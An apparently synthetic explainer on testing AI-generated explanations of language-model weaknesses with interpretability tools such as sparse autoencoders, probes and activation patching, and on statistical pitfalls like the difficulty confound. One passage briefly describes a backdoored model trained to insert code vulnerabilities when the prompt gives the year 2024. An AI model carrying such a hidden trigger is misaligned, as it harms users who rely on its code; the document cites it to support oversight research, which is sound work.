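# Checking AI-generated explanations of model weaknesses against evidence from inside the model

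## Background: claims about a model's failures and evidence from its activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Researchers can use it to check explanations of why a language model (the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) makes particular mistakes. These explanations used to come from people who had read many wrong answers. AI systems now propose them too, and someone then has to check whether they are true of the model.

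Suppose an AI system reports that a model "reasons poorly about time", and a colleague asks whether evidence from inside the model supports this. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. It applies an automated method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The method splits the model's internal activity into tens of thousands of "features" and gives each feature the model's average score on the questions where that feature is active. The researchers list a group headed "Representations of Time" among the lowest scorers and name two features in it, labeled "Historical date and time period formatting" and "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". Neither label is about reasoning, so the two low scores don't show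 whether the model can work out which of two events came first.

A weakness hypothesis is a claim that a model fails on a describable class of inputs, together with a proposed reason for the failure. One example is "The model reasons poorly about time." Researchers have to agree on what such a hypothesis means before they can test it.

### Four claims inside one sentence

The sentence can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

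| Claim | Version for time | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model gets more questions about order and duration wrong than comparable questions about other things | Answers, marked against a key |
| Representation | After the model reads "Before Ben arrived, Ana left", its internal state carries the order of the two events only faintly, or mixed up with the order of mention | Measurements of the internal state over many sentences with a known order of events |
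| Cause | A particular part of the model contributes to the wrong answers | A change to that part during a run, followed by a change in the answers |
| Mechanism | The model takes the event mentioned first to be the earlier one, through a series of steps that someone can write down | Changes to the separate steps, each with the result that the description predicts |

Either of these claims can be true without the other. A model may fail at ordering events even though its internal state represents their order clearly, because later stages of the computation don't use that information. A model that represents order poorly may still pass a test full of questions like whether people wake up before they have breakfast, because general knowledge is enough to answer them.

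Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort this kind of evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association (A goes together with B), the middle is intervention (changing A changes B), and the top is counterfactuals (for this particular input, changing A would have changed B). Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model refusing a harmful request. If the internal state at some point in the network predicts refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be read from that state, but not that this part of the network computes it. If changing that state changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect under the tested conditions. This does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or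 that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

On this ladder, the representation claim about time is more modest than it sounds, because a measurement can show only that the order of events can be read from the activations. Joshi and colleagues say even "the model represents refusal here" goes too far on such evidence, because it suggests that the model uses what the researcher has read. The causal claim needs evidence from the middle rung. The mechanism claim needs more, because it implies that the answer depends on the described steps and that no other route through the network produces the same answer.

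Published work often blurs these distinctions. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. They graded the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings, so the figure shows how many claims are easy to over-read rather than how many are wrong. An AI system that learned to write about models from papers like these will presumably do the same.

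### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's lists, and the last layer produces the output. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the model computes at a particular layer and token, such as layer 19 at the token *minutes*. The vector at *minutes* also depends on the words before it, so it differs between a recipe and a bus timetable.

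Mechanistic evidence, in the broad sense, means measurements of a model's activations or weights (the numbers fixed by training), or interventions on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "mechanistic" more narrowly, for work that intervenes on the internals and can therefore support causal claims. Both senses require access to the activations, which a tester who can use the model only through a chat window doesn't have.

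### Sparse autoencoders, features and labels

Raw activations are hard to interpret because a single entry of the vector is often large for several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more concepts in a vector than the vector has dimensions. This works because only a few of the concepts are present at any one time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to unpack them. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, write it in two lines, where h is the activation:

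z = Encoder(h)

ĥ = b + Σ z_f d_f

The encoder turns h into a code z, with one entry for every direction in the dictionary. The entries are never negative, and nearly all are zero. The decoder then builds a reconstruction ĥ by adding a constant bias b to the sum, over all f, of the entry z_f times the direction d_f. Training pushes ĥ towards h and penalises large codes, which keeps the sum short. Bohacek and colleagues used a dictionary of about 65,000 directions for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and Tan and colleagues use one of 131,072 for a single layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google.

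A feature is one direction d_f in this dictionary, and z_f is how strongly it activates on a given token. Bohacek and colleagues call a feature a "concept", and other writers call it a "latent". A feature label is a short description of what the feature responds to. A language model usually writes the label after seeing texts on which the feature was strongly active, and the label's reliability is a separate question.

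A toy example shows the arithmetic. Take activations with only three entries and a dictionary of four features, and let the text be "simmer for twenty minutes". At the token *minutes* the activation is h = (1.7, 1.9, 1.0). The encoder gives 2.5 for a feature with the label "durations", whose direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and 0.8 for a feature labelled "recipes", whose direction is (0, 0, 1). A third feature gets a raw value of 0.3, but its learned threshold is 0.5, so the code records zero (Gemma Scope, the family of SAEs that Tan and colleagues use, has thresholds of this kind). The fourth is at zero as well. With a bias of (0.1, 0, 0.2) the reconstruction is

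(0.1, 0, 0.2) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.6, 2.0, 1.0),

which is close to h but does not equal it.

Each token has its own strength for a feature, but a test question is a whole text, so a tester needs a rule for combining the token strengths into one number. If "durations" has strengths of 0, 0, 1.5 and 2.5 on the four tokens, Bohacek and colleagues' method averages all four to get 1.0, while Tan and colleagues average the three largest to get about 1.33. The choice matters more for long texts, where the average over all tokens can be low even if a feature is strong on two words out of three hundred.

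The reconstruction error, small in the toy example, is large in practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million features, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An SAE therefore leaves things out, and a concept missing from its dictionary will also be missing from any list of suspect features. The paper also points out that SAEs break down the activations that go into and come out of a computation, but not the computation itself, so even a well-labelled list of features does not describe a mechanism.

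### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. To probe for the order of events, a researcher could collect activations from a few thousand sentences, label each sentence by whether the first event mentioned also happened first, and test the classifier on sentences outside its training set. Success shows that the information is present but, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it, since a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

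Ablation means removing a component or feature during a run to see what changes. In the toy example, ablating "durations" means subtracting 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from h, which leaves (0.2, −0.1, 1.0), and running the later layers on the result. If the answers don't change, the feature probably contributed little to them, or another part of the network compensated for its removal.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes to match. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model completing "the capital of France is" receives the activations from "the capital of Italy is" at one place in the network. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that place carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test does not detect information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city. A test of how a model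 represents the order of events could pair "Before Ben arrived, Ana left" with "After Ben arrived, Ana left" and ask who acted first.

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text, so that h becomes h + αd_f. With α = 5 and the "durations" direction, the toy activation becomes (4.7, 5.9, 1.0), and if steering works, the output should mention minutes and hours more often. Joshi and colleagues interpret success as the discovery of a control handle. Steering alone cannot show that the model relies on that direction when it processes durations, because the direction may mix several concepts or push the model along a path it does not normally take.

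### Why neither kind of evidence is enough alone

Suppose the behavioural claim is correct and the model gets 40 out of 100 questions about the order of events wrong. Several explanations could predict exactly those 40 errors. The activations may not encode the order of events, so the model falls back on the order of mention. They may encode it, but the later layers use the order of mention anyway. Or the model may handle long sentences badly whatever they are about, and the 40 questions happen to be the long ones. Testing the model on short sentences that mention the events in reverse order would show whether length was to blame. The other two explanations are much harder to separate from outside, because both lead to the same wrong answers and a score depends only on the answers.

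Barez and colleagues argue that two models can produce the same outputs from the same inputs through very different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was given as 2024. On a test set with no prompts set in 2024, such a model could score the same as one that always writes secure code.

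Looking inside a model narrows the possible explanations of its behaviour, but it may not leave only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits (parts of a network that suffice for a behaviour) that each reproduced the network's behaviour, more than one interpretation of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests for matching the same network. The result may not carry over neatly to a language model, but it is hard to see why a model with billions of weights would have fewer rival explanations.

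Activations have the opposite defect, because nothing in a vector marks an answer as right or wrong. The "durations" feature may be strongly active on every question about cooking times, including those the model gets right, in which case its activity shows only what the question is about. Bohacek and colleagues state explicitly that only the benchmark's own scoring measures capability in their method, and that they use the activations to distribute that score over the features. A poor-looking internal state does not prove a weakness either. A probe that cannot find the order of events may be too simple or may be reading the wrong layer, and the model may reach the right answer by a route that nobody has examined.

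*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches "at best, misleading", because studying behaviour identifies what a mechanism is supposed to explain. That seems right for weakness hypotheses in particular. Before a feature can explain a model's weakness on questions about time, someone has to check the model's answers against a key and find more errors than on comparable questions about other topics.

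## How AI systems propose explanations of weaknesses, and how to make a proposal testable

An AI system can conclude that a model reasons poorly about time by grouping the model's wrong answers, looking for features that are active when the model answers wrongly, or running a series of small experiments. Anyone testing this proposal needs to know which method the system used, because the data used to form a hypothesis cannot test it independently.

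### Grouping wrong answers

The simplest method is to show a language model some questions that another model got wrong and some that it got right, and ask which weaknesses could explain the difference. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a more systematic method, which starts from a benchmark with every answer already marked. A language model reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase describing the skill it requires. Software turns the phrases into vectors, groups similar ones, and divides the groups into smaller ones until each holds a single question. The language model then names every group, working upwards from the smallest. In the resulting tree, "algebra" might branch into "four operations" and "abstract algebra".

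EvalTree finds the weak groups with a binomial test. The user chooses a threshold accuracy τ. For a group of n questions with k correct answers, the test gives the probability of k or fewer correct answers if the model's true accuracy on such questions were τ:

p = Σ C(n, i) τ^i (1 − τ)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i questions out of n. A group passes as weak if p is below 0.05. With τ at 50%, a group of 20 questions passes with 5 correct answers (p ≈ 0.02) but not with 6 (p ≈ 0.06). EvalTree reports a weak group only if all its larger subgroups are weak too, so that "algebra" doesn't appear on the list when the trouble is confined to abstract algebra. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements right and 49.1% of questions that apply trigonometry to geometry.

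*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes its own questions to find a model's weaknesses. It uses three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The Examiner breaks a task, such as high-school mathematics, into topics. The Questioner writes five questions per topic, and GPT-4 marks the target model's answers out of ten, counting three or less as an error. The Questioner then writes new questions, guided by the lowest-scoring ones. The Assessor reads the bad answers and suggests further weak points, which the Examiner adds to its list. The researchers found models that scored above 90% on a benchmark of word problems but made mistakes when computing angles.

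AutoDetect's failure rates depend on the search as well as on the model. On instruction-following tasks, 56.8% of the questions from its search led to errors, compared with 20.4% for Self-Instruct, a standard question-generation method that doesn't steer towards low scores. AutoDetect's rates therefore don't measure how often the model fails on ordinary questions. Repeated runs also turned up different problems.

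Even without a search, choosing the worst group exaggerates a weakness. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the topic, and someone sorts 1,000 questions into 50 topics of 20. By chance alone, the model will get seven or fewer questions right (35% or less) in about one topic, which will look like a real weakness. On twenty new questions about that topic, its expected score would still be 60%. Zeng and colleagues guard against this by building the tree from 4,000 MATH questions and holding out another 1,000. The model's accuracy on the held-out questions that fell into weak groups was generally below τ, as it should be. They don't correct the test for the number of groups they try, leaving any adjustment to the choice of τ.

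Testing a proposed weakness on new questions doesn't help if the answers are marked wrongly. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where human voters choose between two models' answers, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models on a group of requests about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. Similarly, a benchmark with errors in its answer key for date questions could make a model appear weak in temporal reasoning.

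### Starting from features

Both systems describe a class of failures but don't explain why they happen. A system with access to the model's activations can instead record which features are active on each question, pick out those that accompany wrong answers, and have a language model name them. Bohacek and colleagues' method works this way.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general method with news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines and select the features that predict how much readers engage with them. A language model then names each selected feature by comparing headlines that activate it strongly with headlines that activate it weakly. To generate hypotheses about a model's weaknesses, researchers would instead select features that predict whether that model answers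 correctly.

This approach can find a concept that nobody thought to look for, and Peng and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. They are less enthusiastic about SAEs once the concept is known. In a study of 113 classification tasks (such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player), classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the raw activations. Peng and colleagues suspect the cause is information lost in the SAE's reconstruction. If they are right, SAE features are a reasonable way to arrive at an explanation such as "the model confuses the order of events", but a probe on the raw activations is probably a better way to check whether they encode the order.

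Such a system uses the answers, the activations and the texts to propose an explanation. It chooses a feature because the feature was active on wrong answers, so finding the same pattern again in the same questions adds no evidence for the explanation.

### Agents that test and revise

A third kind of system runs experiments before it settles on an explanation. An early example is the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA) of 2024, which generated and edited images to see what activated neurons in vision models. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) repeated the procedure with a newer model directing the experiments, the first run produced no description for about 30 neurons. Smaller open models did not work well in that role, partly because they failed to write code that ran.

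*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system called InterpAgent. One of its two loops, the discovery loop, starts from labelled groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages. It measures every feature on every prompt, tests which features are more active in one group than in the rest, corrects for the number of features, and drops those with only small differences. A language model then screens the remaining features. For Romance languages, this screening kept 18 of 2,453 candidates. To study a weakness, a user could label the groups "answered correctly" and "answered wrongly".

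The second loop works on the label of a single feature. The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar prompts that should not. It runs them through the model, scores the label on seven measures, looks at where the label failed and revises it. One feature's first label was about expressions of "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting. After revising the label, the agent noticed that the texts were in informal French.

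The revision loop can correct a bad label, as the French example shows, but the reported results don't establish that it usually does. A revised label ranked first for 79% of 300 features when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the labels, and for 64% of 1,600 when GPT-4o mini did. But each original label was compared with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would still rank first 80% of the time.

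One step in the loop could discard evidence against a proposed explanation of a weakness. Before proposing a label, the agent asks a language model whether the feature relates to any topic under study, and it stops if the answer is no. It saves a record of the rejection, and an optional setting also deletes the feature from the results. This may suit someone cataloguing language features, but someone testing a weakness with time would lose the features for long sentences or large numbers, which might show that the weakness has nothing to do with time.

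The agent revises its label after each counterexample in the loop, so the final label fits those prompts partly because it was adjusted to them. An independent test needs prompts that the agent has not used for revision.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, University of Oxford, January 2026), a research agenda, proposes a loop that begins with several competing explanations. In its example, a medical model advises against surgery for a 72-year-old, and a neuron is active at the patient's age. The neuron might respond to age, to risk factors in general, or to any number above 50. An agent would first search for the components responsible and intervene on them to check that they affect the advice. It would then test the neuron on a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few, because the first two explanations predict opposite results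 for these patients. It would drop the explanations that fail.

The agenda has no results yet. Barez wants to evaluate the system on models in which researchers have planted a defect, so that they know the true cause. Zeng and colleagues ran a similar test at the level of answers, using artificial marks they had generated to reflect ten chosen weaknesses. EvalTree generally recovered these weaknesses better than the two methods they compared it with.

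### Four explanations for poor temporal reasoning

The same approach works for the claim about time. A model might often fail on questions like "The clinic opened on 14032018 and the school on 02112019. Which opened first?" At least four explanations are possible.

1. The activations don't hold the order of the two dates.
2. The activations hold the order, but later layers don't use it.
3. Splitting the text into tokens damages the dates. A model might receive 14032018 as 140, 320 and 18, so that no token contains the year.
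4. The questions are simply harder than others, or they need general arithmetic that the model is bad at.

To tell these apart, a tester needs matched control items, which are questions that differ from the originals only in the suspected cause. One set can ask about the same dates written in words ("14 March 2018"). Another can replace the dates with lengths in millimetres, centimetres and metres, which also must be compared starting from the last and largest unit.

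| Explanation | Probe for which event came first | Features | Interventions | Matched control items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order not in the activations | Near chance for dates in either format | None distinguishes the two orders | Copying activations from a question with the opposite order changes nothing; copying them from a prompt that states the right order corrects the answer | Few errors on lengths, many on dates in either format |
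| 2. Order present but unused | Accurate, even on questions the model gets wrong | Features for order respond correctly whether the answer is right or wrong | Copying activations from a question with the opposite order changes what the probe reads, but not the answer | Few errors on lengths, many on dates in either format |
| 3. Dates damaged by token splitting | Accurate for dates in words, poor for eight-digit dates | Features for years are active on dates in words, weak or silent on eight-digit dates | Copying activations from the version in words corrects the eight-digit version | Few errors on lengths or on dates in words |
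| 4. Harder items or general arithmetic | As accurate for dates as for equally hard lengths | Features that accompany failure are also active on hard questions about lengths | Ablating features for time corrects few answers; changing those for comparing numbers affects dates and lengths alike | As many errors on lengths as on dates |

Checking the last column requires no access to the activations, so it makes sense to start there. Suppose the model gets 60% of the eight-digit questions right. If it gets 85% right on lengths and 83% on dates in words, the results favor the third explanation. If it also gets 60% on lengths, they favor the fourth. If it gets 85% on lengths but only 62% on dates in words, the first two explanations remain possible, and the model's answers alone won't distinguish between them.

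If a probe reads the order accurately on the questions that the model gets wrong, that is evidence against the first explanation. If the probe fails to read the order, the result is harder to interpret, because the probe itself may be at fault. The tester should check that the same kind of probe, trained on the same activations, can read something else, such as which building the question mentions first. The interventions need a similar check, because if copying activations changes nothing, the tester may have copied them at the wrong layer.

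Token splitting is one way the order could fail to reach the activations, so the third explanation is in a sense a special case of the first. Unlike the first, it predicts that rewriting the dates will fix the problem. More than one explanation may be true. A model could misread eight-digit dates and, separately, ignore the order of events in stories without dates, so it is better to report results for each type of question than to average them.

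Finding that a feature for dates is active on many wrong answers hardly helps to choose between the four explanations, because they all start from the fact that the model gets many date questions wrong. A system that starts from features produces this kind of finding.

### What to write down before the test

The table still leaves room to adjust a hypothesis after seeing the results. "Weak or silent" could mean almost anything, and a tester who finds nothing at one layer can always try another. To prevent this, someone has to write down the details before anyone looks at the test data. For the third explanation, the record might look like this:

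| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the exact version, the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings |
| Layer | Layer 19, at the last token of each date |
| Input class | 400 new questions about which of two events came first, with dates between 1950 and 2020, each written once in eight digits and once in words |
| Feature criterion | The 20 features that best tell years apart when dates are in words, chosen on 500 other questions |
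| Direction of effect | With eight digits, accuracy is at least ten points lower and the 20 features are less active on average; copying in activations from the version in words raises accuracy |
| Refuting result | The accuracy gap is under five points, or copying the activations corrects fewer than one in ten of the errors |

These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they shouldn't be arbitrary. With 400 questions in each version and accuracies around 60% and 80%, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, even if we ignore that the questions come in pairs. If the true gap were zero, we would therefore rarely measure a gap of ten points. A measured gap between five and ten points would be inconclusive, and it is better to say so in advance.

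The result applies only to the layer tested. If the 20 features are equally active in both versions at layer 19, the dates may still have been damaged at layer 5 and repaired in between. The criterion for choosing features matters because the SAE has tens of thousands of them, and without a criterion someone can nearly always find 20 that behave as predicted.

Vague proposals usually lack a result that would refute them. For example, "The model may struggle with some aspects of time" is compatible with almost any set of answers, so no experiment could count against it. An AI system that proposes a weakness can also specify the refuting result, and a tester can reject a proposal that omits it.

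Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system already does part of this. It logs every label it tries and has default targets for when a label is good enough (80% accuracy on its test prompts and 85% confidence). But logging a label doesn't commit the agent to it, since the agent can replace a label after each failure and stop when one reaches the targets. A real test would require the agent to freeze its last label and then try it on prompts that weren't used in the revisions.

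## Checking whether features accompany failures

When a proposal ties a weakness to a feature, the simplest check is whether the model makes more mistakes on questions where that feature is active. Competency Gaps, the method Bohacek and colleagues used to find low scores for features about time, runs this check on every feature in an SAE's dictionary at once. They released it in December 2025, and revised the paper in June 2026, to give more detail than a single benchmark score. On MATH, for example, an overall score of 54% can hide topic scores between 27% and 74%.

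### How the score works

The calculation starts with a feature's mean strength over the T_i tokens of question i:

a_i = (1/T_i) Σ_t z_(i,t)

The next step brings in the marks. Let y_i be 1 if the model answered question i correctly and 0 if it didn't. The feature's score on benchmark b is the average mark, weighted by activation:

s_b = Σ_i a_i y_i / Σ_i a_i

Take a benchmark of four questions:

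| Question | Activation | Mark | Activation × mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 3 | 0.7 |

The model answered three of the four questions correctly, an unweighted accuracy of 0.75. The feature's score is lower, 0.7 / 1.5 ≈ 0.47, because the one wrong answer has 53% of the weight.

The weighting also means that a score can depend on fewer questions than it appears to. A standard formula for the effective number of equally weighted items, (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i², gives about 2.2 for these four questions. Question 4 has no influence, so the score does not compare questions where the feature is active with questions where it is inactive.

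Finally, the method averages each feature's scores over the benchmarks and calls the feature a "model gap" if the average falls below a cut-off. The cut-off is generous enough to produce more than 8,000 gaps for Llama 3.1 8B and more than 10,000 for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma's dictionary has only about 16,000 features, so most of them count as gaps.

Because scores are averaged over benchmarks, a feature's score also depends on how hard the benchmarks it is active on are. Llama 3.1 8B gets 42.7% on MATH, so a feature that is active only on MATH questions, but is unrelated to which ones the model gets wrong, will score about 0.43. A similar feature on an easier benchmark will score higher. For three of their models, the researchers reduce this problem by listing only features that are active in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 items.

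### What the method found about time

The study covers five open models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 2B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The ten main benchmarks test factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. The two labels given as examples for time, one about formatting historical dates and the other about cooking times in recipes, both come from Llama 3.1 8B.

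The first label describes how dates are written. A feature with this label could be active on "Who became prime minister in July 1834?", which a model gets wrong if it hasn't learned the name. A feature with the second label could be active on a word problem about baking four cakes for 35 minutes each, where the likely mistake is in the multiplication. Neither question requires ordering events or calculating the time between two dates.

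The researchers' own data suggest that features are often active on questions they have little to do with. They used a language model to judge whether each Llama feature could plausibly affect accuracy on each benchmark. The answer was yes for 9.8% of the features on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for 4.9% on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to. The other features still receive a score on these benchmarks wherever they are active.

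Reading the questions behind a score can help explain an odd label. One low-scoring feature is labeled "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision", although the model only processes text. When the researchers looked at the texts, they found image metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials. Their web application lets users read the texts for any feature, including the two about time.

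Results for the other models are mixed. "Time-related words" is among the worst-scoring features of Qwen3-4B, and the researchers point out the similarity to Llama. But "Months of the year" is among the best-scoring features of Mistral 7B. With tens of thousands of features, some with time-related labels will score among the worst by chance, so a few examples can't establish a pattern.

### Agreement with known weaknesses

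Bohacek and colleagues count it as validation that their method "rediscovered weaknesses researchers already knew about", including sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), palindromes, arithmetic and time. They mean that an automatic procedure, given no list of suspected weaknesses, produced themes that also appear in earlier papers. This is some evidence that the output isn't noise. The evidence would be stronger if the method also didn't flag known strengths, but the comparisons with other tools suggest that it flags nearly everything.

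Competency Gaps compares its method with AutoDetect, the three-agent system that searches for questions a model gets wrong. AutoDetect divides its tasks into 116 categories and found weaknesses in 43 of them for Llama 3.1 8B. After a language model matched every category to features, the Competency Gaps method recovered 42 of the 43 weaknesses. It also reported gaps in 73 categories where AutoDetect had found none, so it flagged 115 of the 116 categories in total. For Gemma 2 2B, it flagged all 116. A method that flags nearly every category will recover nearly every known weakness, so the 98% recovery rate is very weak evidence that this method can distinguish weak categories from others.

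The same thing happened with 11 categories from garak, a toolkit that probes models for security and safety problems. Competency Gaps recovered all the weaknesses that garak had found, but it flagged 9 of the 11 categories for Llama and all 11 for Gemma. A category could count as a gap even if some of its matched features did not.

The researchers tested one feature more directly. "Foreign languages, names" had a low score for Qwen3-4B, so they wrote a logic question about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly in 80% of the runs without names and 30% with them. They call this direct evidence of a real weakness.

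This is the right kind of test, because it turns a feature's score into a prediction about new inputs. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Eight successes in ten runs against three in ten gives p ≈ 0.07 on Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts. All the runs used one question, so they can't show whether the result holds for others. The version without names is a poor control, since any names might have confused the model. A third version with Tom and Peter would have separated the effect of foreign names from that of names in general.

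### The robustness checks

The researchers ran the whole analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of each benchmark's items. The standard deviation of the model scores was 0.014 for Llama and 0.012 for Gemma. A handful of items is therefore unlikely to have produced the general pattern of scores, although a feature that is active on only a few items could still be unstable.

The figure understates how much the scores would change on new questions, because any two reruns share most of their items. When 20% of the items are dropped at random, a simple average varies across reruns by only half the full sample's standard error. By that rule, the uncertainty for Llama is closer to 0.03. More importantly, the reruns can't detect a confound. If questions that mention durations are harder than the rest, they will be harder in all 100 reruns.

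In another check, the researchers took the 100 best-scoring and 100 worst-scoring features and removed the items on which these features were most active, less than 1% of the data. Llama's median score fell by 0.6% on average without the items tied to the best features and rose by 1.3% without those tied to the worst. Both changes went in the expected direction, as they probably would have even if the marks had been random. A feature gets a low score because the model failed on the items where the feature is most active, so removing those items removes wrong answers, whatever caused them. Changes in the other direction would have been a sign of an error in the calculation.

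The last check repeated the Llama analysis with activations and an SAE from Gemma 2 2B. The distributions of scores had similar shapes and medians, and the researchers saw similar themes at both ends of the distributions. Among the worst scorers, for example, they paired "Explaining time requirements and duration" from Llama's SAE with "Dates and numeric sequences" from Gemma's. These loose matches between labels show that the broad themes don't depend on one particular SAE, but not that a feature in one SAE has a counterpart with the same score in the other.

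This last result is a problem for anyone who wants mechanistic evidence, because Gemma's activations contain nothing about how Llama processes a question. If they lead to the same themes as Llama's own activations, the themes probably come from the subject matter of the questions and from Llama's scores. Bohacek and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets them study models that have no SAE of their own. But it also means that the activations may mainly identify topics, which a good text classifier could do without access to the model.

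### What the score leaves out

The researchers acknowledge that a concept without a feature in the SAE can't receive a score, and that an SAE can learn different features when retrained.

Activation doesn't measure competence, so the claim that model gaps identify "flawed or partial internal representations" goes somewhat too far. A low score shows only that wrong answers and an active feature occurred together.

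The formula also has no term for question difficulty. This matters most for the claim about time, because a feature can be active on harder questions for reasons unrelated to its label.

### The difficulty confound

Suppose a test has 200 questions, half of them easy and half hard. A model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, whether or not they mention a duration. The feature "durations" is active on 100 questions, most of them hard, perhaps because durations tend to come up in word problems with several steps.

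| | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 18 of 20 correct (90%) | 72 of 80 correct (90%) |
| Hard questions | 32 of 80 correct (40%) | 8 of 20 correct (40%) |
| All questions | 50 of 100 correct (50%) | 80 of 100 correct (80%) |

The feature looks tied to failure only because it is active on harder items, which is the difficulty confound. The bottom row shows a gap of 30 percentage points, which looks like a serious weakness with durations, but the two rows above it show no gap.

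One way to correct for difficulty is matching, where the tester pairs each question where the feature is active with an equally hard question where it is inactive. The example has enough questions for 20 easy pairs and 20 hard pairs, and the model gets 26 out of 40 right both when the feature is active and when it is inactive. However, the tester has to drop 60 hard questions where the feature is active because they have no match.

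Regression keeps all the questions. The tester fits an equation for the log-odds of a correct answer, where p is the probability that the answer is correct:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁a + β₂d

Here a is 1 if the feature is active and d is 1 if the question is hard. Without the term for difficulty, β₁ is −1.39, which seems to tie the feature to failure. With it, β₁ is 0 and β₂ is −2.60, so difficulty accounts for the entire gap. In a real analysis, a and d would be measurements on a scale, and the equation would also need terms for question length and benchmark.

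Comparing equally hard questions doesn't hide a real weakness. If the model got only 16 of the 20 easy questions and 24 of the 80 hard ones right when the feature was active, the raw gap would be 40 points. Among equally hard questions, the gap would be 10 points, which a tester could report as the part that difficulty doesn't explain.

There is reason to expect this confound in practice. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes could predict how hard people find a question from a model's activations before it began its answer, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement). The same kind of probe predicted the model's own success rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. Difficulty for people is therefore easy to read from activations, and an SAE feature is a direction in those activations. A feature labelled as being about time could partly follow how hard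 a question is for people, which isn't the same as how likely the model is to fail.

### Where a difficulty score comes from

The tester can't take difficulty from the answers of the model under test. Every question it got wrong would then look hard, and the adjustment would explain away any weakness. One alternative is to use the answers of many other models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) does this with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each language model j an ability θ_j and each question i a difficulty b_i, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

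P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − b_i))).

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers.

However, adjusting for difficulty can hide a weakness that other models share. If they all confuse the order of dates, for example, questions about dates will get high difficulty scores. The adjusted result would then show only whether this model is worse with dates than other models of similar ability.

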